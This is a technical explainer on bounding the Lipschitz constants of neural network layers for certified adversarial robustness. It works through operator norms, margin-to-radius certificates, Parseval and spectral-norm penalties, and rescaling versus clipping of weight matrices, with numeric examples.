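# Penalties and hard projections for bounding the norms of neural network layers

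## Norm bounds on layers and what a robustness certificate needs

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class from an input, such as an image, and predicts the class with the highest score. An attacker can change the prediction of most trained classifiers by altering an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Training a network on such examples makes new ones harder to find, but it gives no guarantee against untried attacks. A certificate gives a guarantee for one particular input, in the form of a computed radius within which the prediction provably does not change.

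Developers can get robustness certificates by limiting how much each layer of the network can amplify a change in its input. They can do this with a penalty on large weights during training, or with a hard limit that they reimpose after every training step. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the past decade of this work, attributes the approach's appeal to how little computation it needs. Once a developer knows the limit on amplification, a certificate takes a single evaluation of the network. By contrast, deciding exactly whether any change within a given radius alters the prediction is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, and so impractical for large ones.

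### Lipschitz constants and operator norms

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the constant depends on how one measures length. The l1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. The choice matters in practice. A limit of 0.01 in l∞ lets every pixel of an image move by 0.01 at once, whereas the same limit in l1 is a budget that all the pixels share.

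A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, derive the layer's Lipschitz constant from the definition. Subtracting the outputs for two inputs x and x′ cancels the biases and leaves W(x − x′). The constant is therefore the largest value of ‖Wa‖ / ‖a‖ over all nonzero vectors a, which is the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Convolutions are linear maps too, so the same definition covers them.

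Each of the three norms has its own rule. For l1, add up the absolute values in each column of W and take the largest sum. For l∞, do the same with the rows. For l2, take the largest singular value of W, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW; this is the spectral norm. Consider the matrix

W = [[3, 0], [4, 5]].

The columns of W = [[3, 0], [4, 5]] add up to 7 and 5, so its l1 operator norm is 7. Its rows add up to 3 and 9, so its l∞ operator norm is 9. Its spectral norm is √45 ≈ 6.708, because the larger eigenvalue of WᵀW = [[25, 20], [20, 25]] is 45 and the smaller is 5. Two inputs are enough to attain all three norms. W sends (1, 0) to (3, 4), which increases the l1 length from 1 to 7. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), which increases the largest entry from 1 to 9 and the Euclidean length from √2 to √90, a factor of √45.

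The three norms differ in how easy they are to compute. Gouk and colleagues note that the column and row sums can be computed exactly in time proportional to the number of weights. For a large layer, Gouk and colleagues approximate the spectral norm with an iterative method.

### The product bound

A network applies its layers one after another. If the first layer stretches differences by a factor of at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. Extending this argument to all the layers shows that the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants. This product bound requires only that every layer use the same norm, so that each layer's output is measured in the same way as the next layer's input.

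Most popular activation functions, which sit between the linear layers, do not change the product. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest, so two numbers are never further apart after ReLU than before it. No coordinate of a difference between two vectors grows, and neither does the length of the difference in any of the three norms, so the Lipschitz constant of ReLU is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives constants of 1 for tanh and softplus, 1/4 for the sigmoid, about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU. Ten GELU activations in a row contribute a factor of about 3.4, and leaving it out would make the certified radii larger than the bound supports by that factor.

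Other common components need their own factors:

- A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, so its constant is at most 1 plus the product for those layers.
- Batch normalization, once training is over, multiplies each channel by a fixed number, and the largest of these in absolute value is its constant.
- Max pooling has constant 1 if the pooling windows do not overlap. In l2, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, bound the overlapping case by the square root of the number of windows that share an input.
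- Standard dot-product attention, the core of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so the product bound does not exist for an ordinary transformer.

### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the vector of scores and M the margin, the top score minus the runner-up. Let L be a Lipschitz bound for F in the lp norm, meaning any proven upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. If changing the input by δ changes the scores by Δ, then ‖Δ‖ is at most L‖δ‖ by the definition of L.

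For some class j to overtake the predicted class y, the two scores must close a gap of at least M between them, so |Δ_y| + |Δ_j| must be at least M. Hölder's inequality limits that sum:

|Δ_y| + |Δ_j| ≤ 2^(1/q) · (|Δ_y|^p + |Δ_j|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖.

Here q is the exponent conjugate to p, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. (For l∞ the middle expression becomes the larger of the two changes.) As long as the right-hand side stays below M, no class can overtake. This gives the certificate:

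radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (2^(1/q) · L).

The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for l1, √2 for l2 and 2 for l∞. It varies because in l1 the changes in the two scores together must stay within the limit, while in l∞ each score can change by the full limit at once. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the l2 case, and *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proved the general case. No smaller factor is valid if only M and L are known. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows this with a function whose top two scores move towards each other at the maximum permitted rate and meet exactly at the radius.

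The bound L has to hold for the whole score vector. If a developer knows only that each score separately has constant L, the factor is 2 in every norm. Li and colleagues had to use this weaker rule for comparison models that computed each class score with a separate network.

Suppose a network has the single layer W, two classes and no bias, and its input is (1, 1). The scores are 3 and 9, so the network predicts the second class with a margin of 6. Because the network is linear, the true distance to the decision boundary is easy to find. The boundary is the line x₁ + 5x₂ = 0, where the two scores are equal.

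| Norm | Operator norm of W | Factor | Certified radius | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 7 | 1 | 0.857 | 1.2 |
| l2 | 6.708 | √2 | 0.632 | 1.177 |
| l∞ | 9 | 2 | 0.333 | 1 |

All three certificates are valid but conservative, even though the operator norms are exact, because they reduce the last layer to one number. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a second l2 formula that avoids this. For each rival class, it takes the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix, here (1, 5). It then divides the gap between their scores by the product of that difference's length and a Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers. With no earlier layers, the result is 6/√26 ≈ 1.177, the exact distance.

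A network with a large l2 robustness radius may have only a very small one in l∞, because an l∞ change of size t can have a Euclidean length of t times the square root of the number of pixels. In one of the networks that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained, a median l2 radius of 1.02 corresponded to only 0.036 in l∞. This is the main reason to control the norm that matches the attack of interest.

A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. If the network misclassifies an image by a wide margin, the wrong prediction still receives a certificate. The usual summary figure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a stated radius.

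### The bound must hold for the final weights

Any evaluation of the network produces the margin, but the margin alone gives almost no information about robustness. Brau and colleagues track the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 image classifier as they move away from one test image. It starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

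The certified radius has L in its denominator, so overestimating L makes the radius smaller than it could be but still valid, while underestimating L makes it larger than the proof supports. A certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the operator norms of the final weights, which the network uses to make predictions, however they were trained. A network trained without norm control can have valid certificates, though their radii will probably be tiny. Training under a strict limit does not guarantee valid certificates if the training program enforced the limit with power iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from below, and nobody checked the final norms with a method that gives an upper bound, such as Gram iteration.

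What training does decide is whether the certificates are large enough to be useful. There are three common ways to keep the norms down.

The first is a penalty. The developer adds a term to the training loss that grows with the norms (Parseval and spectral penalties are the best-known kinds) or takes a small separate step that reduces such a term. If a larger norm lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty, the norm grows. The strength of the penalty alone does not set an upper limit on the norms, so the developer learns how large they are only by bounding them after training.

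The second way is to let the optimizer take its normal step and then correct any matrix whose norm exceeds the limit. Rescaling divides the matrix by a single number. Gouk and colleagues divide W by max(1, ‖W‖/λ), where λ is the limit for each layer, so a matrix already within the limit is unchanged. With d layers and 1-Lipschitz activations, the product bound is λ^d. For λ = 1 in the l2 norm, the example matrix shrinks to about [[0.447, 0], [0.596, 0.745]]. Projection replaces a matrix that exceeds the limit with the nearest one that meets it, and the nearest matrix depends on how distance is measured.

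The third way, forward-pass normalization, keeps an unconstrained matrix V in storage and uses a normalized copy of it, such as V divided by its spectral norm, each time the network runs. V can grow freely during training because the division cancels the growth. The certificate applies to the normalized matrix, not V, and its validity depends on the accuracy of the norm used in the division. After training, the developer can compute the normalized matrix once and store it, so predictions take no more computation than in an ordinary network.

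### Unproven and false certificates

A bound is sound if it always holds, and a certifier is sound if every certificate it issues is true. When a certifier uses too low a value for L, the proof behind its certificates fails, which leaves them unproven but not necessarily false. A certificate is false if some input within its radius gets a different prediction.

Suppose a program returns 5 for the spectral norm of the example matrix W, instead of 6.708. The radius at (1, 1) becomes 6/(5√2) ≈ 0.849, which is unproven but still true, because the decision boundary is 1.177 away. If the program returns 3, the radius becomes 1.414, which is false because the prediction flips for some inputs at a distance of 1.2.

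Deeper networks leave more room for such luck, because the product bound assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. Take two copies of W with a ReLU between them. The product bounds are 49 in l1, 45 in l2 and 81 in l∞, while the true Lipschitz constants are 41, about 41.2 and 57. The l2 bound is too high because the first layer stretches the direction (1, 1) the most but sends it to (3, 9), which is not the direction that the second layer stretches the most. A program that underestimated each spectral norm as 6.5 would get a product of 42.25, which still exceeds the true constant of about 41.2, so every radius computed from it would be true.

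The gap can be far larger in a real network. In a small convolutional network trained without norm control, Tsuzuku and colleagues found a layer-by-layer bound 39.9 times their estimate of the true constant. Their estimate was the largest gradient they could find, which can only be too low, so the real ratio may be somewhat smaller. With this bound, the median certified radius was only 0.012, while their attacks needed a median change of 0.97 to alter a prediction. The network may well have been robust to most changes between those two sizes, but the bound was too loose to prove it.

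This slack makes errors hard to notice. An attack that finds a counterexample inside the radius proves a certificate false, but a failed attack proves nothing, and with a bound 40 times too high, a certifier could underestimate L badly before any attack exposed it. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same network to have prediction margins large enough to certify, the ratio fell from 39.9 to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Such training makes certificates useful, but it also removes most of the slack that would have made an underestimated norm harmless.

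## Penalties that push norms down without bounding them

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Parseval penalty, which pushes every singular value of each weight matrix towards 1, to make image classifiers harder to attack. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) aimed for better accuracy on new images, and its spectral norm penalty pushes down only the largest singular value. With either penalty, a layer's norm tends to settle where the effect of the penalty cancels that of the classification loss.

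### The Parseval step

A matrix W has orthonormal rows if every row has length 1 and every two rows are perpendicular. WWᵀ is then the identity matrix I, and all the singular values of W are 1. Cisse and colleagues penalize the departure from this condition:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WWᵀ − I‖_F²

The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The product appears in the paper sometimes as WWᵀ and sometimes as WᵀW. If W has fewer rows than columns, only WWᵀ can equal the identity. The inconsistency does not affect training, because the two versions of the penalty differ by a constant and have the same gradient.

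After each ordinary optimizer step, the training program makes a second update to every hidden layer:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The paper's pseudocode labels this line "Projection", but the update takes one small gradient step on the penalty. A projection would instead replace W by the nearest matrix with orthonormal rows. The gradient of R is 2β(WWᵀ − I)W, so the update subtracts half of it from W. (The paper prints the gradient without the 2, which changes only the meaning of β.) Cisse and colleagues explain that fully minimizing the penalty after every optimizer step would keep the rows orthonormal but require too much computation, so they take only one step.

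The step leaves the singular vectors of W alone and changes each singular value separately:

σ → (1 + β)σ − βσ³

Values above 1 fall, values below 1 rise, and 1 does not change. If σ = 1 + e for a small error e, the error after one step is about (1 − 2β)e, so each step removes only a fraction 2β of it. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 for the CIFAR image datasets. At that strength, a step removes 0.06% of the error, and halving the error takes about 1,150 steps, or three passes through the 50,000 training images in batches of 128.

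For the matrix W = [[3, 0], [4, 5]], one step with β = 0.0003 gives about [[2.978, −0.018], [3.941, 4.940]] and lowers the spectral norm from 6.708 to 6.620. With no classification loss to oppose the penalty, the norm would take about 2,900 steps to fall to 1.1.

A much larger β turns the same formula into a real projection algorithm. Brau and colleagues point out that with β = 1/2 the update becomes σ → 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which is one round of the Björck–Bowie iteration, a standard method for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Near 1, each round roughly squares the error, so a singular value of 1.1 goes to 0.9845 and then to 0.9996. The starting norm has to be small enough, though. The formula would send the example matrix's norm of 6.708 to about −141, so Brau and colleagues first rescale the matrix to a norm of at most 1. One round is not enough even with the larger β, and *Preventing Gradient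 Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* uses 20. The Parseval step with β = 0.0003 moves each singular value only 0.06% as far as one of these rounds would.

For large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues also save computation by applying the step to a random sample of the rows. With 30% of the rows, the step takes about 9% as much computation. It then acts on the singular values of the sampled submatrix, which can differ from those of W. Suppose W has two identical rows (0.9, 0). Its spectral norm is 1.27, but each row alone has a length below 1, so a step on one row lengthens it and raises the norm of the whole matrix. Only steps that sample both rows push them apart or shrink them. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) reimplemented the method for a smaller network, applied the step to all the rows, and described it simply as approximate gradient descent on a regularizer.

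### Where the norm settles

The optimizer step on the classification loss also changes the singular values. Suppose it raises the largest one by a small amount δ each time. The Parseval step lowers it by βσ(σ² − 1). The two cancel when

σ³ − σ = δ/β.

With β = 0.0003 and δ = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 1/3 and σ settles near 1.137. If the loss pushes ten times as hard, σ settles near 1.72, and if it pushes a hundred times as hard, near 3.32. The penalty grows quickly with σ, so even a strong push does not raise σ very far, but σ stays above 1 for as long as the push continues.

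Small excesses over 1 also multiply across layers, so ten layers with a norm of 1.137 each have a product bound of about 3.6. A program that took each norm to be 1 would report certified radii 3.6 times as large as that bound supports. Cisse and colleagues say the Lipschitz constants of their layers are constrained to be smaller than 1, but this is too strong a claim for the weight matrices. The word "constrained" does fit the weights used to combine branches. Where a residual network adds the outputs of two branches, a Parseval network takes a weighted average with learned weights, and training projects those weights exactly after each step so that they are never negative and always sum to 1.

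The balance point also depends on the learning rate, because the optimizer multiplies the loss gradient by the learning rate, while the Parseval step uses only β. In the CIFAR runs with residual networks, Cisse and colleagues cut the learning rate three times, each time to a fifth of its previous value. If the loss gradient stayed the same, the first cut would reduce δ from 0.0001 to 0.00002 and the balance point from 1.137 to 1.032. Singular values measured at the end of training can therefore be much closer to 1 than they were halfway through.

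### The spectral norm regularizer

Yoshida and Miyato add a term to the training loss itself:

(λ/2) · Σ σ₁²

The sum runs over the layers, σ₁ is the spectral norm of each layer's matrix, and λ sets the penalty's strength. For one layer, the gradient of the penalty is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where v₁ is the unit input direction that the layer stretches most and u₁ is the direction of the corresponding output. The formula requires the largest singular value to be strictly larger than the second. Yoshida and Miyato argue that numerical error prevents exact ties in practice.

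In the example matrix, v₁ points along (1, 1) and u₁ along (1, 3), and σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ is [[1.5, 1.5], [4.5, 4.5]]. Subtracting a small multiple of this matrix from W lowers the larger singular value, 6.708, and leaves the other, 2.236, unchanged. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, would shrink both by the same percentage. Yoshida and Miyato prefer their penalty because a matrix that shrinks its input in every direction may lose useful information. Their plot of the singular values of a trained DenseNet layer agrees with this reasoning. The spectrum is flat with their penalty, but with weight decay it has the same skewed shape as with no penalty.

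Computing σ₁, u₁ and v₁ exactly at every step would be slow, so the training program keeps an estimate of v₁ for each layer and improves it with one round of power iteration per optimizer step. Yoshida and Miyato found one round adequate because the weights change little between steps. The result is accurate enough to choose a direction for pushing the weights, but the estimate of σ₁ can be too low, so it cannot serve as an upper bound.

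To find where σ₁ settles, let g be the pull of the loss, meaning the rate at which the classification loss falls as σ₁ increases. With learning rate η, one step changes σ₁ by about η(g − λσ₁). The change is zero when

σ₁ = g/λ.

With g = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, σ₁ settles at 2. Unlike in the Parseval step, the learning rate cancels out because it multiplies both the penalty and the loss. It still determines how long σ₁ takes to reach that value.

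Yoshida and Miyato chose λ = 0.01 by a grid search for good test accuracy across their networks and batch sizes, not to reach any target norm. With batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four of their settings. For example, a VGG network on CIFAR-10 reached 88.5% with the penalty, 86.3% with weight decay and 85.8% with neither. With batches of 64, the penalty came first in two settings and slightly behind weight decay in the other two. These figures measure accuracy on unaltered test images, not certified radii.

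### Why the coefficient does not set a limit

The balance point depends on g, which varies with the data, the architecture, the other layers and the stage of training, so a developer does not know the balance point before training. It also depends on whether the program sums or averages the loss over a batch. Summing over a batch of 128 images instead of averaging makes every gradient of the loss 128 times as large. With λ still at 0.01 and nothing else changed, the balance point in the example would move from 2 to 256.

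The choice of λ does limit the norms at the minimum of the objective, but only very weakly. A network with all its weights and biases at zero gives ten classes equal probability, so its cross-entropy loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and its penalty is zero. A network that minimizes the whole objective therefore has an objective of at most 2.30, and its penalty can't exceed that either. With λ = 0.01, no layer of that network can have a norm above 21.5, but the product bound for ten layers could still be about 200 million. Training also may not reach the minimum. A developer could check whether the final objective is below 2.30, but that requires bounding the norms directly, which makes this argument unnecessary.

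Increasing the coefficient reduces the excess without removing it. Ablin, Vary and colleagues (2023) work this out in *Infeasible Deterministic, Stochastic, and Variance-Reduction Algorithms for Optimization under Orthogonality Constraints* for a loss that is linear in the weights and a penalty of (λ/4)‖WᵀW − I‖_F². Each singular value x of the minimizer satisfies x³ − x = m/λ, the same cubic equation as for the Parseval step, where m is the size of the loss gradient in that singular direction. For large λ the solution is close to 1 + m/(2λ), so doubling λ roughly halves the excess. If m = 1, the singular value is 1.325 with λ = 1 and 1.0005 with λ = 1,000.

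A large λ also slows training. Orthonormal matrices form a curved surface in the space of all matrices, and the penalty is constant along that surface but rises steeply away from it. The steep direction forces gradient descent to take small steps, so it makes slow progress along the surface toward a lower classification loss. Ablin and colleagues show that the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to λ. They also trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-18, for 150 epochs. With λ = 1, the networks reached good test accuracy, but the total distance of their layers from orthogonality was about 10⁻³. With λ = 1,000, that distance fell to about 10⁻⁸, but test accuracy was poor.

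The classical remedy is to solve a series of problems with increasing penalty coefficients. *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the penalized problem approaches strict orthogonality in this way. In theory, though, some violation remains at any finite coefficient whenever violating the constraint would lower the loss.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should not use fixed penalties for requirements that a model has to meet. They criticize adding the constrained quantity itself to the loss with a fixed weight, but exempt classical methods that penalize only the violation of a constraint. Their criticism fits the spectral norm regularizer better than the Parseval penalty. The regularizer has no target, so it keeps pushing a norm down even when the norm is already small enough.

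They also show that the right coefficient may not exist. In their example, cos x is minimized for x between 0 and π/2 while sin x is kept below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals the limit. Minimizing cos x + c · sin x instead gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which meets the limit but makes sin x smaller than necessary. No value of c gives the constrained solution. Training a neural network is also a non-convex problem, so increasing λ gradually may not reduce the norm gradually.

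### Later orthogonality penalties

Later work changed how the penalty measures departure from orthogonality. *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (2018) compares several versions, including one called SRIP. SRIP penalizes the spectral norm of WᵀW − I instead of its Frobenius norm, so it acts only on the singular value σ whose square is furthest from 1. If there is only one such value and it is above 1, a penalty with coefficient κ pushes it down with strength 2κσ. Unlike the Parseval push, this does not fade as σ approaches 1. If κ is greater than g/2, where g is the pull of the loss, the penalty can therefore hold σ at 1. With a smaller κ, σ settles at g/(2κ). This improves on the quadratic penalty, but the κ needed to hold σ at 1 still depends on g.

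Most of these methods arrange a convolutional layer's filters as the rows of a matrix and penalize that matrix. The norm of this matrix is not the norm of the convolution, because neighbouring filter positions overlap and use the same pixels more than once. In the one-dimensional case, Cisse and colleagues account for this by dividing the layer's output by the square root of the filter width. Without such a factor, the convolution can have a norm above 1 even when the matrix has orthonormal rows.

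A developer can also enforce a norm constraint approximately while the weights are changing quickly, then tighten it before anyone uses the network. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) runs only a few rounds of the Björck–Bowie iteration during most of training and more towards the end, with no loss of performance in its classification experiments.

### Parseval networks under attack

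Cisse and colleagues tested their step on a network with four hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on CIFAR-10 with the 30% row sample. They plotted histograms of the singular values in the first and fourth layers. With the Parseval step, the values cluster tightly around 1. Plain training spreads them widely, with nearly as many small values as large ones, and weight decay leaves many close to zero.

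The histograms are good evidence that the penalty works as intended on most of the spectrum, but weaker evidence about the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Each of these layers has 2,048 singular values, so one outlier at 1.3 would be almost invisible in the histogram.

The main robustness experiments used wide residual networks, 28 layers deep for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cisse and colleagues attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that should increase the loss. They give the size of the attack as a signal-to-noise ratio, where 40 means that the change has 1% of the Euclidean length of the image and 33 means 2.2%. The table gives each network's test accuracy, in percent, after training without adversarial examples.

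| Dataset and training | No attack | Ratio 50 | Ratio 45 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval step only | 95.82 | 91.85 | 88.56 | 78.79 | 61.38 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval step and averaging | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval step only | 81.07 | 70.33 | 63.78 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
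| CIFAR-100, Parseval step and averaging | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |

The full method beats standard training in every column, by almost 11 points on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 40, and does not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Much of the gain under stronger attacks comes from averaging the residual branches. Networks trained with the Parseval step alone did worse than standard ones under the strongest attack on both datasets.

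Training on adversarial examples helped more at that level. A standard CIFAR-10 network trained this way got 84.87% at a ratio of 33, against 69.10% for the full Parseval method without such training. Combining the two gave 84.53%. On CIFAR-100, the combination got 39.56%, below the 51.78% from adversarial training alone.

These percentages all come from one attack and are not certified accuracy. The attack takes a single gradient step, which is a fairly weak search for adversarial examples, and a stronger search might find changes of the same size that make the network misclassify more of the images. The attack also limits the largest change to any pixel (an l∞ limit), while the penalty controls the l2 norm.

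The training procedure as it stands would not support a certificate either. Cisse and colleagues apply the Parseval step only to the hidden layers and leave the last layer to ordinary weight decay. But a network can move its amplification from one layer to another. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next gives exactly the same scores. An unconstrained last layer can therefore cancel the effect of the constraints on the earlier ones.

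### Tuning a penalty

The balance equations give a reasonable first guess for the coefficient. A developer can train briefly without the penalty, measure how much each optimizer step raises the largest singular value, and solve for the coefficient that holds the norm at a chosen target c. For the Parseval step, this coefficient is β = δ/(c³ − c). With δ = 0.0001 and a target of 1.05, β should be about 0.0009, three times the value that Cisse and colleagues used for CIFAR. For the spectral norm regularizer, the coefficient is λ = g/c.

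The guessed coefficient will usually be too low. Increasing the scores tends to reduce cross-entropy more when the scores are small, so shrinking the norm strengthens the loss gradient that opposes the penalty. The developer then has to train the network, bound the final norms, adjust the coefficient and train again. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven complete training runs to find an acceptable coefficient for a different constraint, that half of a network's weights be zero, even though they halved the search interval each time. A coefficient that works for one network may also fail for another, so changing the architecture can mean starting the search again.

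They recommend letting the program adjust the coefficient during training. For a limit c on the spectral norm, the added term would be μ(σ₁ − c), and after each step the program would update the multiplier μ by

μ ← max(0, μ + η′(σ₁ − c)),

where η′ is a second learning rate. As long as the norm is above the limit, μ grows and so does the push on the norm. When the norm is below the limit, μ shrinks. If the process settles with the limit active, σ₁ equals c and μ equals g, so the program has found the unknown pull by itself, usually in one run. It need not settle smoothly, however. On the cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues needed an update rule with enough damping to reach the solution. The norm can also be above the limit at any particular step, including the last one, so this method gives better control over the norm but still no bound.

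### Monitoring and drift

It is worth recording an upper bound on each layer's norm at regular intervals, together with the product of these bounds. With the Parseval penalty, computing an upper bound takes little extra computation. If the Frobenius norm of WWᵀ − I is ε, then no singular value of W exceeds √(1 + ε). Ablin and colleagues use this fact to keep their weights in a safe region. For the example matrix, ε is 44.2, which gives a bound of 6.72 against a true norm of 6.708. The bound is much looser for a large matrix with many small errors. If all 2,048 singular values of a layer are 1.01, the bound is 1.38. A tighter method makes sense later in training, or whenever this bound is worryingly high.

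*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) gives an example of such monitoring. It tracks upper bounds on the norm of a ResNet-18 layer during training on CIFAR-100, with and without a penalty on the norm. The penalty lowered the norm substantially, and it also lowered the norm of the convolution combined with the batch normalization that follows it. The second result matters more for a certificate because batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation during training. If a penalty merely made all the weights of a convolution smaller, the normalization would scale the channels back up, and a plot of the convolution's norm alone would show an improvement that the network as a whole did not have.

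Drift is a slow rise in the norms, often after accuracy has stopped improving. Once a network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, training can still reduce the cross-entropy loss by increasing the weights, which makes the scores larger. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) includes a theoretical result on unbounded growth of the Lipschitz bound near convergence. A penalty opposes this growth, but the norm at which the penalty balances the pull of the loss, g, still changes when g does. With λ = 0.01, an increase in g from 0.02 to 0.03 eventually raises the norm from 2 to 3.

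The norm can move toward its balance point too slowly to notice. If g is constant, each step of plain gradient descent on the regularized loss closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, half the gap closes in about 700 steps. After two tenfold cuts in the learning rate, which Yoshida and Miyato made halfway and three-quarters of the way through training, it takes about 70,000 steps. Their momentum setting of 0.9 would reduce this roughly tenfold, to about nine passes through the CIFAR-100 training set in batches of 64. A flat curve late in training may therefore only reflect a low learning rate, and later fine-tuning at a higher rate can start the norms moving again.

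Drift also compounds across layers. If the norms of 20 layers each grow by 1%, the change is hard to see in any one layer's curve, but the product bound grows by 22%, and every certified radius shrinks by 18% unless the margins grow as well.

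## Projecting or rescaling weights after each step in the spectral norm

With a penalty, a layer's norm depends on how strongly the classification loss pushes it up. A hard limit caps the norm regardless of the loss, because the training program shrinks the weight matrix after any step that takes the norm over the limit. The cap is only as accurate as the program's measurement of the norm, and how the program shrinks the matrix affects what the layer can learn.

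### The training loop

In the method of Gouk and colleagues, each training step has three parts:

1. The optimizer computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples and updates all the weights.
2. The program estimates the spectral norm ‖W‖ of every weight matrix.
3. It replaces each matrix W by W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ). Here λ is the limit for the layer, not a penalty coefficient.

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm. The program starts with a random vector x and replaces it with WᵀWx a few times, which turns x towards the direction that W stretches most. It then computes ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ as the estimate. For a convolution, multiplying by W means running the layer without its bias, and multiplying by Wᵀ means running the transposed convolution, which deep learning libraries provide. The program therefore doesn't need to build W, which would be a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix for a layer with 64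 input and 64 output channels on 32×32 images.

After a few rounds the estimate is usually still a little too low, because x points partly in directions that W stretches less, so the rescaled matrix stays above the limit. For example, if W = [[3, 0], [4, 5]], the limit is 3 and x starts at (1, 0), one round gives x = (25, 20) and an estimate of 6.672. The true norm is 6.708, so rescaling W by 3/6.672 leaves it with a norm of 3.016.

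Batch normalization also needs a limit, because its learned multipliers could restore the amplification that rescaling removes from the other layers. Gouk and colleagues rescale these multipliers in the same way. They compute the layer's Lipschitz constant from a moving average of the variances, because the variances of a single batch are noisy.

### Rescaling and clipping

Gouk and colleagues call the third part of the step a projection. This is correct if we measure the distance between two matrices by the operator norm of their difference. Rescaling moves W a distance of ‖W‖ − λ, and by the triangle inequality every matrix with norm at most λ is at least that far from W.

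In Frobenius distance, which treats a matrix as one long vector, the nearest matrix is a different one. It keeps the singular vectors of W, lowers every singular value above λ to λ, and leaves the others alone. This works because the Frobenius distance between two matrices is never smaller than the distance between their ordered lists of singular values. The best possible choice is therefore to move each singular value to the nearest permitted number. For the example matrix and a limit of 3, the two methods give:

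| Method | New matrix | Singular values | Operator-norm distance | Frobenius distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | [[1.342, 0], [1.789, 2.236]] | 3 and 1 | 3.71 | 3.91 |
| Clipping | [[2.171, −0.829], [1.512, 2.512]] | 3 and 2.236 | 3.71 | 3.71 |

The standard proof that projected gradient descent converges requires the Frobenius projection. Gouk and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their step as an "improper projection method".

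Rescaling can prevent gradient descent from reaching the best weights within the limit. Suppose the loss is half the squared Frobenius distance between the layer's weights and the example matrix, and the limit is 3. The best permitted weights are the clipped matrix, with a loss of 6.88, and gradient descent with clipping reaches them. With rescaling, each step adds a small multiple of the difference between the example matrix and the current weights, then shrinks the result. The weights stop changing only when they are a multiple of the example matrix, so they settle at singular values of 3 and 1, with a loss of 7.64. Each gradient step still increases the smaller singular value, but rescaling then cancels the increase.

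Rescaling shrinks every singular value whenever the largest one exceeds the limit. Suppose the largest starts at the limit, and each gradient update raises it by 0.1% without affecting the rest. After 1,000 steps, rescaling has reduced the others to 37% of their original size, and after 5,000 steps to less than 1%. Clipping would have left them unchanged. A layer trained with rescaling can therefore end up amplifying its input as much as the limit allows in a few directions and passing on very little in the others.

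Gouk and colleagues saw no harm to accuracy in their experiments. They suggest this is because people already tend to train deep networks without regard to the conditions for convergence.

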